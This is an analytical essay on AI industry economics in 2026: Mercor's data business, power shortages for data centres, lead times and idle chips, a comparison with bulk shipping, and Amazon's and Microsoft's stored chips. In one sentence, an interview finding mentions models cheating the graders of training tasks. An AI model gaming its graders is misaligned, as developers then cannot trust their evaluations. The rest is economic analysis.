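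The accounts of Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, are more informative about 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts its revenue in the first half of the year at $614 million, more than in all of 2025, with about 91% coming from AI model developers. In July the company's chief executive said that annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Between 60% and 70% of what customers pay goes to the contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes what this means for lawyers.

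Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments, in July (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). By November, investors had put another $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, according to the company (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). This suggests that investors expect developers to keep paying.

These sums are small compared with spending on compute. Mercor's annual revenue, at the July rate, is about a tenth of OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for the year. But Mercor's revenue rate doubled in four months, while that compute budget is only about double the 2025 figure. If Mercor is typical of its industry, developers are spending a growing share of their budgets on data, even as their compute spending grows. This is some evidence of rebalancing, though some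 of Mercor's growth might come from customers leaving its competitors.

Developers also can't turn money into good tasks as quickly as these figures suggest. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to recruit experts but much harder to manage them, check their work and stop models from cheating the graders. One founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. If developers doubled their budgets quickly, most of the additional tasks might be bad.

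Developers can meanwhile change how they use the compute they have. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had trouble with pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and for 18 months all the improvement in its flagship models came from further training of one existing model, GPT-4o. OpenAI shifted compute to this further training, so it still needed chips.

### Power

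Connecting a data centre to the American grid can now take up to seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Paying more won't necessarily shorten the wait, so some developers are building their own power plants. Cleanview identified plans for such plants at 46 data centres with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts.

Far less has been built than announced. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* checked the announcements against satellite images and permits, and by June 2026 had found four such sites completed in the previous 18 months, with 2 gigawatts between them. Elon Musk's xAI accounts for 1.5 of those gigawatts, from dozens of mobile gas turbines at its two sites near Memphis. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on eight turbines since September 2025 because the local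 utility could not connect it for years, and the site will join the grid when it can.

The world's AI chips, as counted in January 2026, would need over 20 gigawatts in total, and on-site plants supply less than a tenth of that. Their share may grow, as Cleanview expects on-site plants to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports plans for about 114 gigawatts worldwide, but many have no tenant or no permit.

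Firms that bypass the grid soon face other shortages. Good (2026) reports waiting times of years for large gas turbines. This helps explain why some developers use trailer-mounted turbines and converted aircraft engines. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI. Developers are paying for awkward and noisy equipment because waiting would cost them more, so none of this suggests that they are neglecting power.

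AI developers' spending on chips is less consistent with the balancing argument. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion deal with Nebius for computing capacity in New Jersey, well before the power for it was certain. Seven of the nine delivery stages depend on an on-site gas plant coming into service in 2026, and by June Nebius was still struggling to get an air permit for it.

Cleanview's report also describes one clear case of a firm not building surplus capacity. Fermi America announced an enormous private power plant in Texas for data centres, but satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months. Fermi has not signed a tenant, and it can't raise the money without one. Investors thus prevented a power plant that would have had no chips to supply. Lenders can't stop Microsoft and other very large companies in the same way, because these companies can pay for much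 of their investment from their own earnings.

### Have chip purchases slowed?

Power, researchers and good training tasks have all been scarce at various times, so chips are the obvious candidate for a surplus. Chip sales have kept growing at the 2.5-fold yearly rate given earlier, whereas they should have dipped at some point if developers cut spending on what they have too much of. Epoch AI also finds that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

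Firms that keep buying chips may be ignoring a surplus, or they may have no surplus because extra chips are still worth more to them than they cost. World sales figures don't show which is true. They also wouldn't show that a single company had cut its orders if its competitors bought the chips instead.

Epoch AI has given a reason to expect the second explanation to hold even as methods improve. It argued that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold over the same period. Epoch AI was responding to the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, after which many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips. V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute that comparable models had used, but Epoch AI argued that this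 kind of progress was not new.

The argument relies on two effects. First, a better method lets the same training run produce a better model, so very large runs become more worthwhile. Second, as AI services get cheaper and better, customers use them in place of other things, above all human labour, so total spending on AI can rise even as the price of each service falls.

Only the effect on training runs concerns the balance between methods and chips, and it follows from complementarity. In the earlier formula, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If both are 10, one more unit of compute adds 10 to capability. If A rises to 40 while T stays at 10, the same extra unit adds 21. The better method makes chips more valuable, so a developer who previously had the right number of them now has too few.

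Epoch AI argues that if customers can easily substitute AI for other goods and services, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, then cheaper AI will take a growing share of all spending. Compute and methods can still be complements, because the elasticity between them describes how a developer chooses to build a model, not whether a customer chooses to use it.

The history shows that better algorithms need not reduce spending on compute. It is weaker evidence that they increase spending, because investors had other reasons to spend more over those years and nobody knows what they would have spent if algorithms had not improved. Epoch AI does not expect the pattern to hold in every case. More efficient cars have tended to lower spending on fuel. Spending on computers grew as a share of the American economy until about 2000 and then shrank, perhaps because the market was saturated. If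 AI stalled at the level of today's chatbots, Epoch AI would expect better algorithms to reduce spending on compute.

So far there is no sign that developers voluntarily cut spending on an input they have too much of. They have worked on each bottleneck in turn while continuing to buy chips. They clearly cut back on a surplus only when choosing between model size and text, and they had to because of the arithmetic. A company that reduced its chip orders because it had chips it couldn't use would be good evidence of a voluntary cut. Amazon and Microsoft have both held chips they could not yet power, so they are the natural places to look. Until such a case turns up, it is safer to assume that a surplus of chips shrinks when the other inputs catch up, and that developers will keep adding to it in the meantime.

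## How much slack builds up while orders are on their way?

Some surplus builds up even when nobody makes a bad decision, because inputs take different amounts of time to arrive. Suppose a developer wants a very large cluster running in January 2029. If the power plant takes two and a half years, the developer has to order it by mid-2026, but it can wait until mid-2028 to order the chips, which take about half a year. Anything it learns in those two years about customers, prices or better methods can change the number of chips it orders, but comes too late to change the size of the plant. The developer still spends on whatever is short, but it has to guess what will be short in 2029.

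Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, blames the AI industry's energy shortage on ignoring an old lesson of supply-chain management. The lesson is that when deliveries are slow and demand is uncertain, the decision that matters is how much capacity to build, years before anyone places an order.

### How long the inputs take

In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated what holds up a developer at each scale of investment, and for how long:

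| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

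These are rough figures, mostly based on a few known projects. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips, for example, and factory equipment from ASML takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and then has to be installed. Projects vary a great deal. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years.

Epoch AI estimated from the table that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though it acknowledges that the true figure could be as little as four months.

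The table leaves out transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one that a data centre can use. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* reports that a large transformer took 24 to 30 months to reach an American buyer before 2020 and can now take up to five years. Its figures come from Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy projects. Other estimates of the current wait are lower. PwC analysts quoted in pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) put the longest waits at four years, and Knowledge at Wharton gives a current figure of about two and a half years.

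Manufacturers have been slow to expand. Fortune (2024) explains that they raised production for the housing boom before 2008, lost heavily in the crash, and now want to be certain that demand will last. Hitachi Energy is building an American plant, but it will not open until 2028.

An Epoch AI essay used its rule to predict that growth in compute would slow. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and that amount had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, somebody would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035.

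So far OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than Epoch AI's rule predicts. The essay put it at roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026. At 2.2-fold a year that increase would have taken 1.7 years, and Epoch AI's rule would have added about seven months. It took about one year. However, a commitment is not the same as installed hardware, and much of what OpenAI uses in 2026 is in buildings that other companies began earlier. The world's total compute also grew a little more slowly in the past year than its average since 2022 (2.6-fold against 3.3-fold), which fits the prediction. But developers are still planning on a huge scale, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of the year. The slowdown may still come, since Epoch AI expected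 the delays to accumulate over a decade, but it would be a mistake to count on it to keep orders modest.

### The share left idle after a surprise

The size of the surplus depends on how wrong the forecast was and how long orders take to arrive. Suppose a firm has exactly enough power for its chips, expects power to grow at a steady rate, and orders chips to match. Power then grows more slowly than expected. The firm notices at once and stops ordering, but the chips it has already ordered keep arriving for one lead time.

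Write L for the lead time in years, g for the planned growth rate and a for the actual growth rate of the limiting input, which here is power. Both rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, so tripling is 1.10, doubling is 0.69 and no growth is 0. After L years the firm has exp(g × L) times as many chips as it started with, and exp(a × L) times as much power. In fixed proportions it can run only as many chips as it has power for, so the share in use is exp(a × L) divided by exp(g × L), and

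idle share = 1 − exp(−(g − a) × L)

If the firm planned to triple its chips every year and the lead time is half a year, 42% of the chips end up idle when power stops growing. If power instead grows at half the planned log rate, or about 1.7-fold a year, 24% end up idle.

The same formula works for buildings that wait for chips. Suppose a developer expects its chips to triple each year and plans its buildings to match, but the chips only double each year. If the buildings take two and a half years to complete, 64% of their capacity is empty when the last one opens. The forecast error is much smaller than in the frozen-power case, but it compounds for five times as long.

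The table gives the idle share for a firm that plans for tripling. In the column for 2.6-fold growth, the firm expected the tripling of 2025 to continue but got 2.6-fold growth, the rate at which total compute grew over the past year.

| Lead time of the input ordered ahead | Limiting input grows 2.6-fold a year | Limiting input doubles | Limiting input stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years (chips) | 7% | 18% | 42% |
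| 1.5 years (data centre) | 19% | 46% | 81% |
| 2.5 years (very large data centre or power plant) | 30% | 64% | 94% |
| 4.5 years (new chip factory) | 47% | 84% | 99% |

The figures for long lead times and no growth are unrealistic, because the limiting input would have to stop growing for years. But even the mild error in the 2.6-fold column leaves almost a third of a power plant unused. The input that takes longest to order can therefore build up the most slack. If Epoch AI's rule is right, the risk also grows with the industry, since projects ten times as large take a year longer. When the limiting input doubles instead of tripling, each extra year of lead time cuts the share in use by another third.

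The formula assumes that a firm notices a shortfall at once, but noticing takes time. If the firm in the frozen-power case takes three months to realise that no more power is coming, it keeps ordering for those months and ends up with 56% of its chips idle instead of 42%. (A firm may also keep buying after it knows about the shortage, but that is a separate decision.) The formula also assumes that the firm can't cancel orders or resell chips. A firm that can do either will have less left over.

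The surplus also shrinks once the orders stop, as long as the limiting input keeps growing. It takes (g − a) × L / a years to disappear, which is half a year for the firm whose power grows at half the planned rate and about a year and a half for the firm with the empty buildings.

Buildings and power plants can have more slack than chips do and still be less dangerous, because they are less likely to cause a sudden jump. A developer with empty buildings can fill them only as fast as it can get chips, which arrive from factories over many months. Chips waiting for power are a smaller share of the total slack, but a single grid connection could put tens of thousands of them to work within days.

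### How late data centres are

Whether chips will wait for power depends partly on how often data centres open late. Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts across roughly 140 projects, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a project typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late.

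Much of the press turned this into a claim about the United States. In *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, for example, Sims applied both the percentage and the 16 gigawatts to American projects. Sightline's figure for planned American capacity was about 12 gigawatts, roughly a third of it under construction. Several headlines also changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled", although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations in total. Sightline's own summary was more confident in some places than in others. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) first called 30% to 50% of the planned capacity unlikely to open before the end of the year, then later wrote that delays on this scale would not be surprising after what happened in 2025.

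In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, dispute the figure. Using satellite images, they find more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They think Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, many from newcomers with no permits, customers or equipment on order. One newcomer announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. SemiAnalysis expects projects like this in 2028 or later. Over six months, its forecast for what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved about 1%, and its forecast for space that other firms build and lease out moved less than 5%.

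Both companies sell data on data centres, and outsiders can't check most of it. SemiAnalysis seems more likely to be right about construction, because it looked at the sites. But its small revisions show only that its view has barely changed, and 2026 is not over. It may also have been too confident about experienced builders. By late September, Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threatened even prominent projects backed by big technology companies.

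Only unexpected delays create slack. Nobody would have ordered chips for a campus with no sign of construction, so no chips sit idle if it fails to open. Sightline's 30% to 50% is therefore not an estimate of how many chips will be without power. SemiAnalysis's revisions are a better guide, although they measure forecasts rather than outcomes. Six months is about how long a chip order takes to arrive, so a buyer with the same forecasts as SemiAnalysis would have had to change its plans by only a few percent while waiting for its chips.

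Because chips have a short lead time, a buyer can learn that a site's power will be late before it has to order the chips. For example, Oracle planned a large campus in New Mexico for OpenAI's Stargate programme, with its own gas supply. In June 2026 it still told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis had warned its clients of a delay in March, and after the gas pipeline ran into trouble with state and federal authorities, it moved its forecast for the first power to 2029. If Oracle needed only half a year to get the chips, it would not have had to order them until the second half of 2026, when the problem was already public. It could then have sent them to another site or not ordered them.

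This protection fails when a delay emerges late. At the New Jersey site where Microsoft had bought capacity from Nebius, the builder announced in March 2025 that it would deliver 100 megawatts by the end of the year. In September an executive was still promising that the first 50-megawatt building would be ready imminently. SemiAnalysis's satellite images from mid-December suggest that only about 25 megawatts were running. If so, a company that had ordered chips in the summer for all 100 megawatts would have had power for about a quarter of them. A company with dozens of sites can move the chips elsewhere, and some of its other buildings may be finished early. A smaller company with one large site can't do this, so small firms are more likely to have a high share of their chips idle, though not a large number.

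Problems with chips can also delay buildings. Core Scientific, which was preparing data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on redesigning them after problems with Nvidia's GB200 system. A data centre takes longer to build than a generation of chips stays current, so its designers often have to guess which chips it will hold.

### When the forecast is too low

Forecasting errors also cause shortages. In April 2026, Albergotti reported on developers who were worried about buying too little compute. Some of them had not expected demand to rise so fast. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work.

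The formula also covers this case if the two growth rates are swapped. If a developer plans for its computing needs to triple each year and they grow tenfold, it will be short 45% of the computing it needs after a half-year lead time, and 84% after a year and a half. A developer in this position has no stock of spare chips, so it would have few machines to plug in if it got more power. A shortage of compute is therefore fairly good evidence that a firm doesn't have a chip overhang, though some of its chips may still be waiting for power.

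When an input is cheap compared with the project it could delay, firms would rather order too much of it than too little. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, Tom's Hardware notes, but one missing part can stop the whole project. Ordering 20% too much electrical equipment would add less than 2% to the cost, while ordering 20% too little could leave a fifth of the chips without power. A sensible buyer will therefore order more than it expects to need, and will usually have some left over.

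Some buyers are doing something like this by paying extra for a place in a transformer factory's schedule before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that customers now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. But if a buyer turns out not to need its place, the factory can give it to the next customer, so this kind of insurance creates less physical slack than one would expect from the number of orders.

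### Shipping as a comparison

Firms that run short of an input may order more than they will need when it arrives. Bulk shipping, the transport of loose cargo such as ore and grain, is a well-studied case because a new ship takes a long time to build. *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market* gives the delay as 18 months or more. The number of ships therefore can't respond quickly to demand, and freight rates swing widely.

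Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when ships earn a lot, owners pay more for used ships and order more new ones, and that the returns afterwards are low. In the model they use to explain this, owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and don't fully account for the ships their competitors are ordering. Orders that look reasonable individually therefore add up to too many ships.

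AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. Within a couple of weeks, Albergotti heard the same worry about too little compute from different developers, and these firms compete for the same customers. If each orders enough chips to win most of the new demand, the industry will have too many, much as telecom companies laid too much fibre in the late 1990s. Something similar is already happening with applications for grid connections. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly from data centres, in a state where record demand is about 85. SemiAnalysis classes 311 gigawatts of demand there as phantom. The requests are evidence of how developers behave, but not of a glut, because filing one costs little and most of the projects haven't been built.

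Slow delivery doesn't fully explain such cycles. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) uses resale prices to estimate what owners thought their ships were worth, then models the industry with shorter delays. It finds that without construction delays, ship prices would be lower, but investment would be higher and considerably more volatile. Delay seems to make buyers more cautious, probably because a ship ordered at the height of a boom may arrive after it ends.

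So a long lead time has two opposite effects. It makes a given error larger, as the idle-share formula shows, but it also makes buyers react less to each piece of good news, which the formula leaves out. The formula's figures for power plants and chip factories are therefore probably too high for an industry whose managers know how long they will have to wait. The transformer makers are an extreme case, since they remember 2008 so well that they would rather leave customers waiting than build a factory they might not need.

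AI also grows far faster than shipping. A surplus of ships can last for years because trade grows by a few percent a year, but a limiting input that doubles annually would absorb a 20% surplus of chips in about four months. The main danger would be a glut that arrived just as the limiting input stopped growing. Delays may also cause one disruption to lead to others later. In a preliminary paper, *Echoes and Delays*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) model an economy in which industries supply one another with delays. A disruption in one industry reaches the others at different times and causes further fluctuations, which they call an echo effect. For example, a chip buyer could adjust to one power shortage just as a late shipment of steel for transformers starts another.

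### What GATE assumes about haste

*GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model from which Tadepalli took his elasticity, represents slow supply in another way, by making rapid expansion more expensive. For a small purchase, cost is roughly proportional to quantity. An H100 costs about $30,000, so a dollar buys capacity for about 10^18 operations a year. For the world as a whole, though, GATE makes cost rise faster than quantity, because rapid expansion strains the semiconductor supply chain. Economists call the extra cost an *adjustment cost*.

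Suppose, using a simpler formula than GATE's, that buying n units of compute in one year costs n². Buying 100 units at once costs 10,000, while buying 25 a year for four years costs 2,500. Anyone who plans ahead will spread the purchases out, so compute grows smoothly and no large stock arrives in one year. Even with its adjustment costs, GATE's recommended investment in AI today is $25 trillion, which Epoch AI itself considers dubious.

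GATE leaves out most of the causes of slack described in this section. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does not explicitly include sequential delays, such as waiting for a permit, then a building, then a grid connection. In the basic version, a single planner chooses all investment and foresees the future perfectly, so it never orders chips for power that fails to arrive. Unlike the shipowners, it also has no competitors whose orders it could overlook. An optional extension adds uncertainty about how much work a given amount of compute can automate, but not about when an electrical transformer will arrive. Data and other inputs besides compute are missing altogether.

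A smooth path in GATE is no evidence that real developers will avoid a surplus, because the model excludes the mistakes that would cause one. Its adjustment costs also imply that a buyer who pays enough can get the compute this year. In the transformer market, a developer can pay to move up the queue, but another customer then waits longer because the factories still deliver the same number of transformers that year.

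## Why would a firm buy chips it cannot yet switch on?

Delays can leave a firm with chips and no power by accident, but they don't explain why a firm would take delivery of chips when it knows the site has no power. Amazon appears to have done this in 2026, which makes it the clearest counter-example to input balancing so far.

### Amazon's early racks

Business Insider first reported the story in October, using internal emails from August. According to Infobae's summary of the report, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks that month through a process called Early Rack Receipt. One email projected another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no power to run them, so Amazon was keeping finished racks in intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no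 clear way to get its incoming racks into data centres.

Buying chips before they can be switched on seems to be partly a policy, not just the result of bad luck with building sites. According to TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), AWS used to take ownership of a rack only when it reached the data centre, but now pays earlier to secure the hardware.

Amazon disputes the suggestion that it has no overall plan for the racks. A spokesperson called keeping finished hardware near its destination "best business practice" and said the company tracks it, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. IBTimes UK also cautions that the report does not show that all the racks are idle. The $5 billion is what AWS expected to receive in August, not the value of the hardware in the warehouses. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI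 hàng tỷ USD* points out that the public doesn't know how much hardware is waiting or for how long.

The longer racks wait to be switched on, the more money a firm has tied up in idle ones. If Amazon receives $3 billion of racks a month and each one waits a month, it has $3 billion of idle racks at any time. If each one waits six months, it has $18 billion.

TechPlugged's *Microsoft Secures 100,000 Nvidia GB300 Chips* gives an estimated price of $3 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the model in the emails. At that price, $3 billion buys about 1,000 racks, which need up to 142 megawatts before cooling. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025, or about 325 megawatts a month, according to a shareholder letter by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that Amazon summarised on its website. As a rough estimate, a month's early racks would therefore need a little under half of the power AWS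 added in an average month of 2025. The rest has to run Amazon's own AI chips and its ordinary cloud servers, so a shortage is quite possible. But the problem looks more like power arriving late, or at the wrong sites, than a general lack of it.

Jassy also wrote that AWS earns money from new capacity as fast as it installs it. That could be true even if AWS had warehouses full of uninstalled racks. When power is the binding input, a cloud company can use every new megawatt immediately, and any surplus will be in chips.

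### Microsoft's chips

Microsoft described the same problem a year earlier. In a November 2025 podcast interview, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem that day. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying that he was short of "warm shells" rather than chips, meaning finished buildings with power and water already connected. He did not say how many chips were waiting.

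Microsoft has since talked mostly about capacity shortages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), Microsoft said on its July 2026 earnings call that demand still exceeded its supply. It also said that it had added 31 data centres and another gigawatt during the quarter and had quickly sold the new capacity.

In August the Guardian reported, from internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed. Outside estimates based on Microsoft's power capacity implied 6.4 million, and Xataka's *Los hiperescaladores tienen miles de chips de IA* (2026) linked the gap to chips still in their boxes. Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate. They start from 10 gigawatts of data centres, as Newmoney's *Microsoft* explains, and assume that all of it serves AI, although some may run other cloud services. Even if the estimates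 were right, they wouldn't show a stockpile, because 6.4 million is the number of chips the power could run, not the number Microsoft owns. The gap would instead suggest data centres without enough chips, which is the opposite of Nadella's complaint.

Microsoft also lowered its spending forecast in October 2026, from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that computing capacity Microsoft was renting from other companies would arrive late, which moved the spending into 2027. The cut was not due to a surplus of chips. An earlier cut, to $175 billion, came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases and did not affect its planned investment, according to BTW Media.

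As the late rentals show, a firm can also deal with the problem by renting. Microsoft has signed about $33 billion of deals with smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave, which supply chips that are already in a powered building. If the power is late, Microsoft gets its capacity late but also pays later, whereas Amazon pays for its early racks whether or not the power comes.

### Reasons to buy early

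A firm may take a rack before its site is ready so that it keeps its place in the queue. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed this behaviour as the "rationing game" in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Suppose a supplier has 60 chips and two customers who need 50 each, and divides the chips in proportion to orders. If both order 50, each gets 30. If one orders 100 instead, it gets 40 and the other gets 20. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and they cancel the excess orders when supply recovers.

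Amazon's racks aren't phantom orders of this kind, because Amazon takes delivery and pays. But rationing could still be why it buys racks before it can use them. If a customer asks the supplier to hold a rack until spring, the supplier may sell it to somebody else. A customer with a warehouse can avoid that risk by taking delivery now and storing the rack.

Whether it makes sense to buy early to keep a place in the queue depends on how scarce chips are, and the evidence is mixed. Chip supply was not Nadella's problem in late 2025, but Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that research teams inside Nvidia were competing for scarce chips in April 2026. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has said that the company has never retired a server with A100 chips, a model from 2020, because customers still want them, though ServerNews' *AWS* suggests that he also wanted to reassure investors about how long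 chips last. Amazon has committed to more than three million Nvidia chips for delivery by the end of 2028, according to TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees*. Nvidia would presumably try hard not to upset a buyer of that size over a few postponed racks, so the queue explains early buying by a small cloud company better than it explains Amazon's.

A firm might also buy early to keep competitors out. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) showed that an established firm can discourage newcomers by holding spare capacity, because they know it could raise output and push down prices as soon as they entered. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1980) objected that this threat has to be believable, and that if a newcomer did enter, the established firm would often do better to leave the spare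 capacity idle than to start a price war. In Dixit's model, the firm still builds more capacity than it otherwise would, but it uses all of it even before anyone enters.

Dixit's objection applies with more force to chips in a warehouse, because Amazon can't threaten anyone with chips it has no power to run. But it can keep them from competitors. Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor* links the early purchases to securing scarce racks ahead of rivals, and Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, has described his company as being in "land-grab mode", according to Parameter. Smaller firms have run short when large ones kept chips for themselves. Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo's *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* describes well-funded start-ups scrambling for the remaining servers at higher prices.

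However, hurting competitors is not the stated aim in any of the published emails. The tactic would also do little against a competitor that was itself short of power. If it did work, it would add to the world's unused capacity, because chips would go to a firm that couldn't run them instead of one that could.

The third motive is to have chips ready if power arrives sooner than expected. A grid connection may come through in March or in September. Chips take about half a year to arrive after they are ordered, so a firm that waits for the connection before ordering will leave the power unused for that long. Jassy said in an interview that Amazon published that AWS normally has to pay for some inputs about six months before they earn anything, and for many of them two years before.

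In the summer of 2025, capacity limits on Amazon's AI service Bedrock drove Epic Games and Thomson Reuters to Google, and Amazon lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue, according to ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?*. Keeping $5 billion of racks in a warehouse as insurance against another shortage would cost $375 million a quarter, assuming an annual holding cost of 30% of their price. The known losses from 2025 wouldn't justify a long wait at that cost, so if Amazon bought the racks as insurance, it must have expected a much more expensive shortage.

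### What a stored chip costs

Suppose that a chip costs $50,000, and that owning it costs 30% of its price a year in depreciation and the cost of capital. One quarter in a warehouse then costs $3,750. Suppose also that the chip could earn $6 an hour if it had power. Over the 2,190 hours in a quarter, it would earn about $13,100 before running costs. Dividing one by the other gives

3,750 / 13,140 ≈ 29%

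As insurance, having the chip ready for a particular quarter is therefore worthwhile if the chance that power will be available is more than about 29%. The firm pays the $3,750 either way but earns the $13,100 only if it can switch the chip on. Electricity makes little difference, because a chip's share of a full rack's power is about 2 kilowatts, which costs roughly $350 a quarter at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

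The queue motive needs a higher chance to justify buying early. The firm stores a chip this quarter so that it has one next quarter, when it expects to have power. If it waits and the chip comes late, it loses $13,100 of earnings next quarter but saves another $3,750 by not owning the chip during that quarter. The net loss is about $9,400, so buying early pays only if the chance of a late delivery is above 40%.

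These results depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which look too favourable to early buying. The assumed chip price is reasonable, since TechPlugged's estimate works out at about $42,000, excluding networking outside the rack. The assumed holding cost may be a little high. Jassy puts the useful life of hardware at about six years, so it loses 17% of its price a year, which leaves 13% for the cost of capital.

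The $6 an hour figure is harder to defend. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* values Microsoft's deal with Nebius at $19.4 billion for about 100,000 GB300 chips. If Microsoft uses them continuously for five years, it pays about $4.43 an hour for each, including the building and power. AWS's chief financial officer, John Felton, has said that the company's AI servers pay for themselves in under three years, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *AWS CFO*. At $6 an hour, the chip in the example would pay for itself in less than one year, before running costs, and Felton would probably have said so if AWS's servers did that.

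The table repeats the calculation with lower earnings. In each case the chip costs $3,750 a quarter to hold.

| Assumed earnings | Earnings per quarter | Chance needed for insurance | Chance needed to keep a place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 an hour | $13,100 | 29% | 40% |
| $4.43 an hour (Nebius deal over five years) | $9,700 | 39% | 63% |
| Chip pays for itself in two years | $6,250 | 60% | never pays |
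| Chip pays for itself in three years | $4,200 | 90% | never pays |

If Felton's "under three years" means about two and a half, storing chips to gain a single quarter is a poor investment unless the power is very likely to arrive. Storing them makes more sense when a firm that lost its place in the queue would wait longer than a quarter for the next chip. At $4.43 an hour, the chance of the power arriving that is needed to justify storage falls from 63% for a one-quarter delay to 16% for a full year's delay.

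A longer wait in the warehouse weakens the case for buying early. Two quarters of storage cost twice as much as one, and the chip falls further behind newer models. Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt, so a firm that is short of power may prefer to use a new power connection for the latest model instead of one that has been stored for a year. This is probably one reason Nadella, according to Wccftech, did not want to buy too much of any one generation.

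### Balancing against power that hasn't arrived

In the fixed-proportions example, a firm that could get only 20 units of power bought only 20 chips because it knew how much power it would have. A firm that has to order chips before it knows this will often do best to buy more than it expects to be able to run.

Suppose a firm expects to have power for 100 chips next quarter, but any number from 60 to 140 is equally likely. It should keep adding chips until the chance of having power for the next one falls to 29%, which happens at 117 chips. On average, about 20 of the 117 (17%) will sit idle. In the worst case 57 will, which is almost half. With 100 chips, the firm would run 90 on average and leave 10 idle. The extra 17 chips raise the average number in use to 97.

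This firm is balancing its inputs correctly, and on average it still has a surplus of chips. In a bad quarter, a visitor to its warehouse would find dozens of expensive machines that the firm couldn't switch on, and might reasonably conclude that its managers had stopped paying attention to power.

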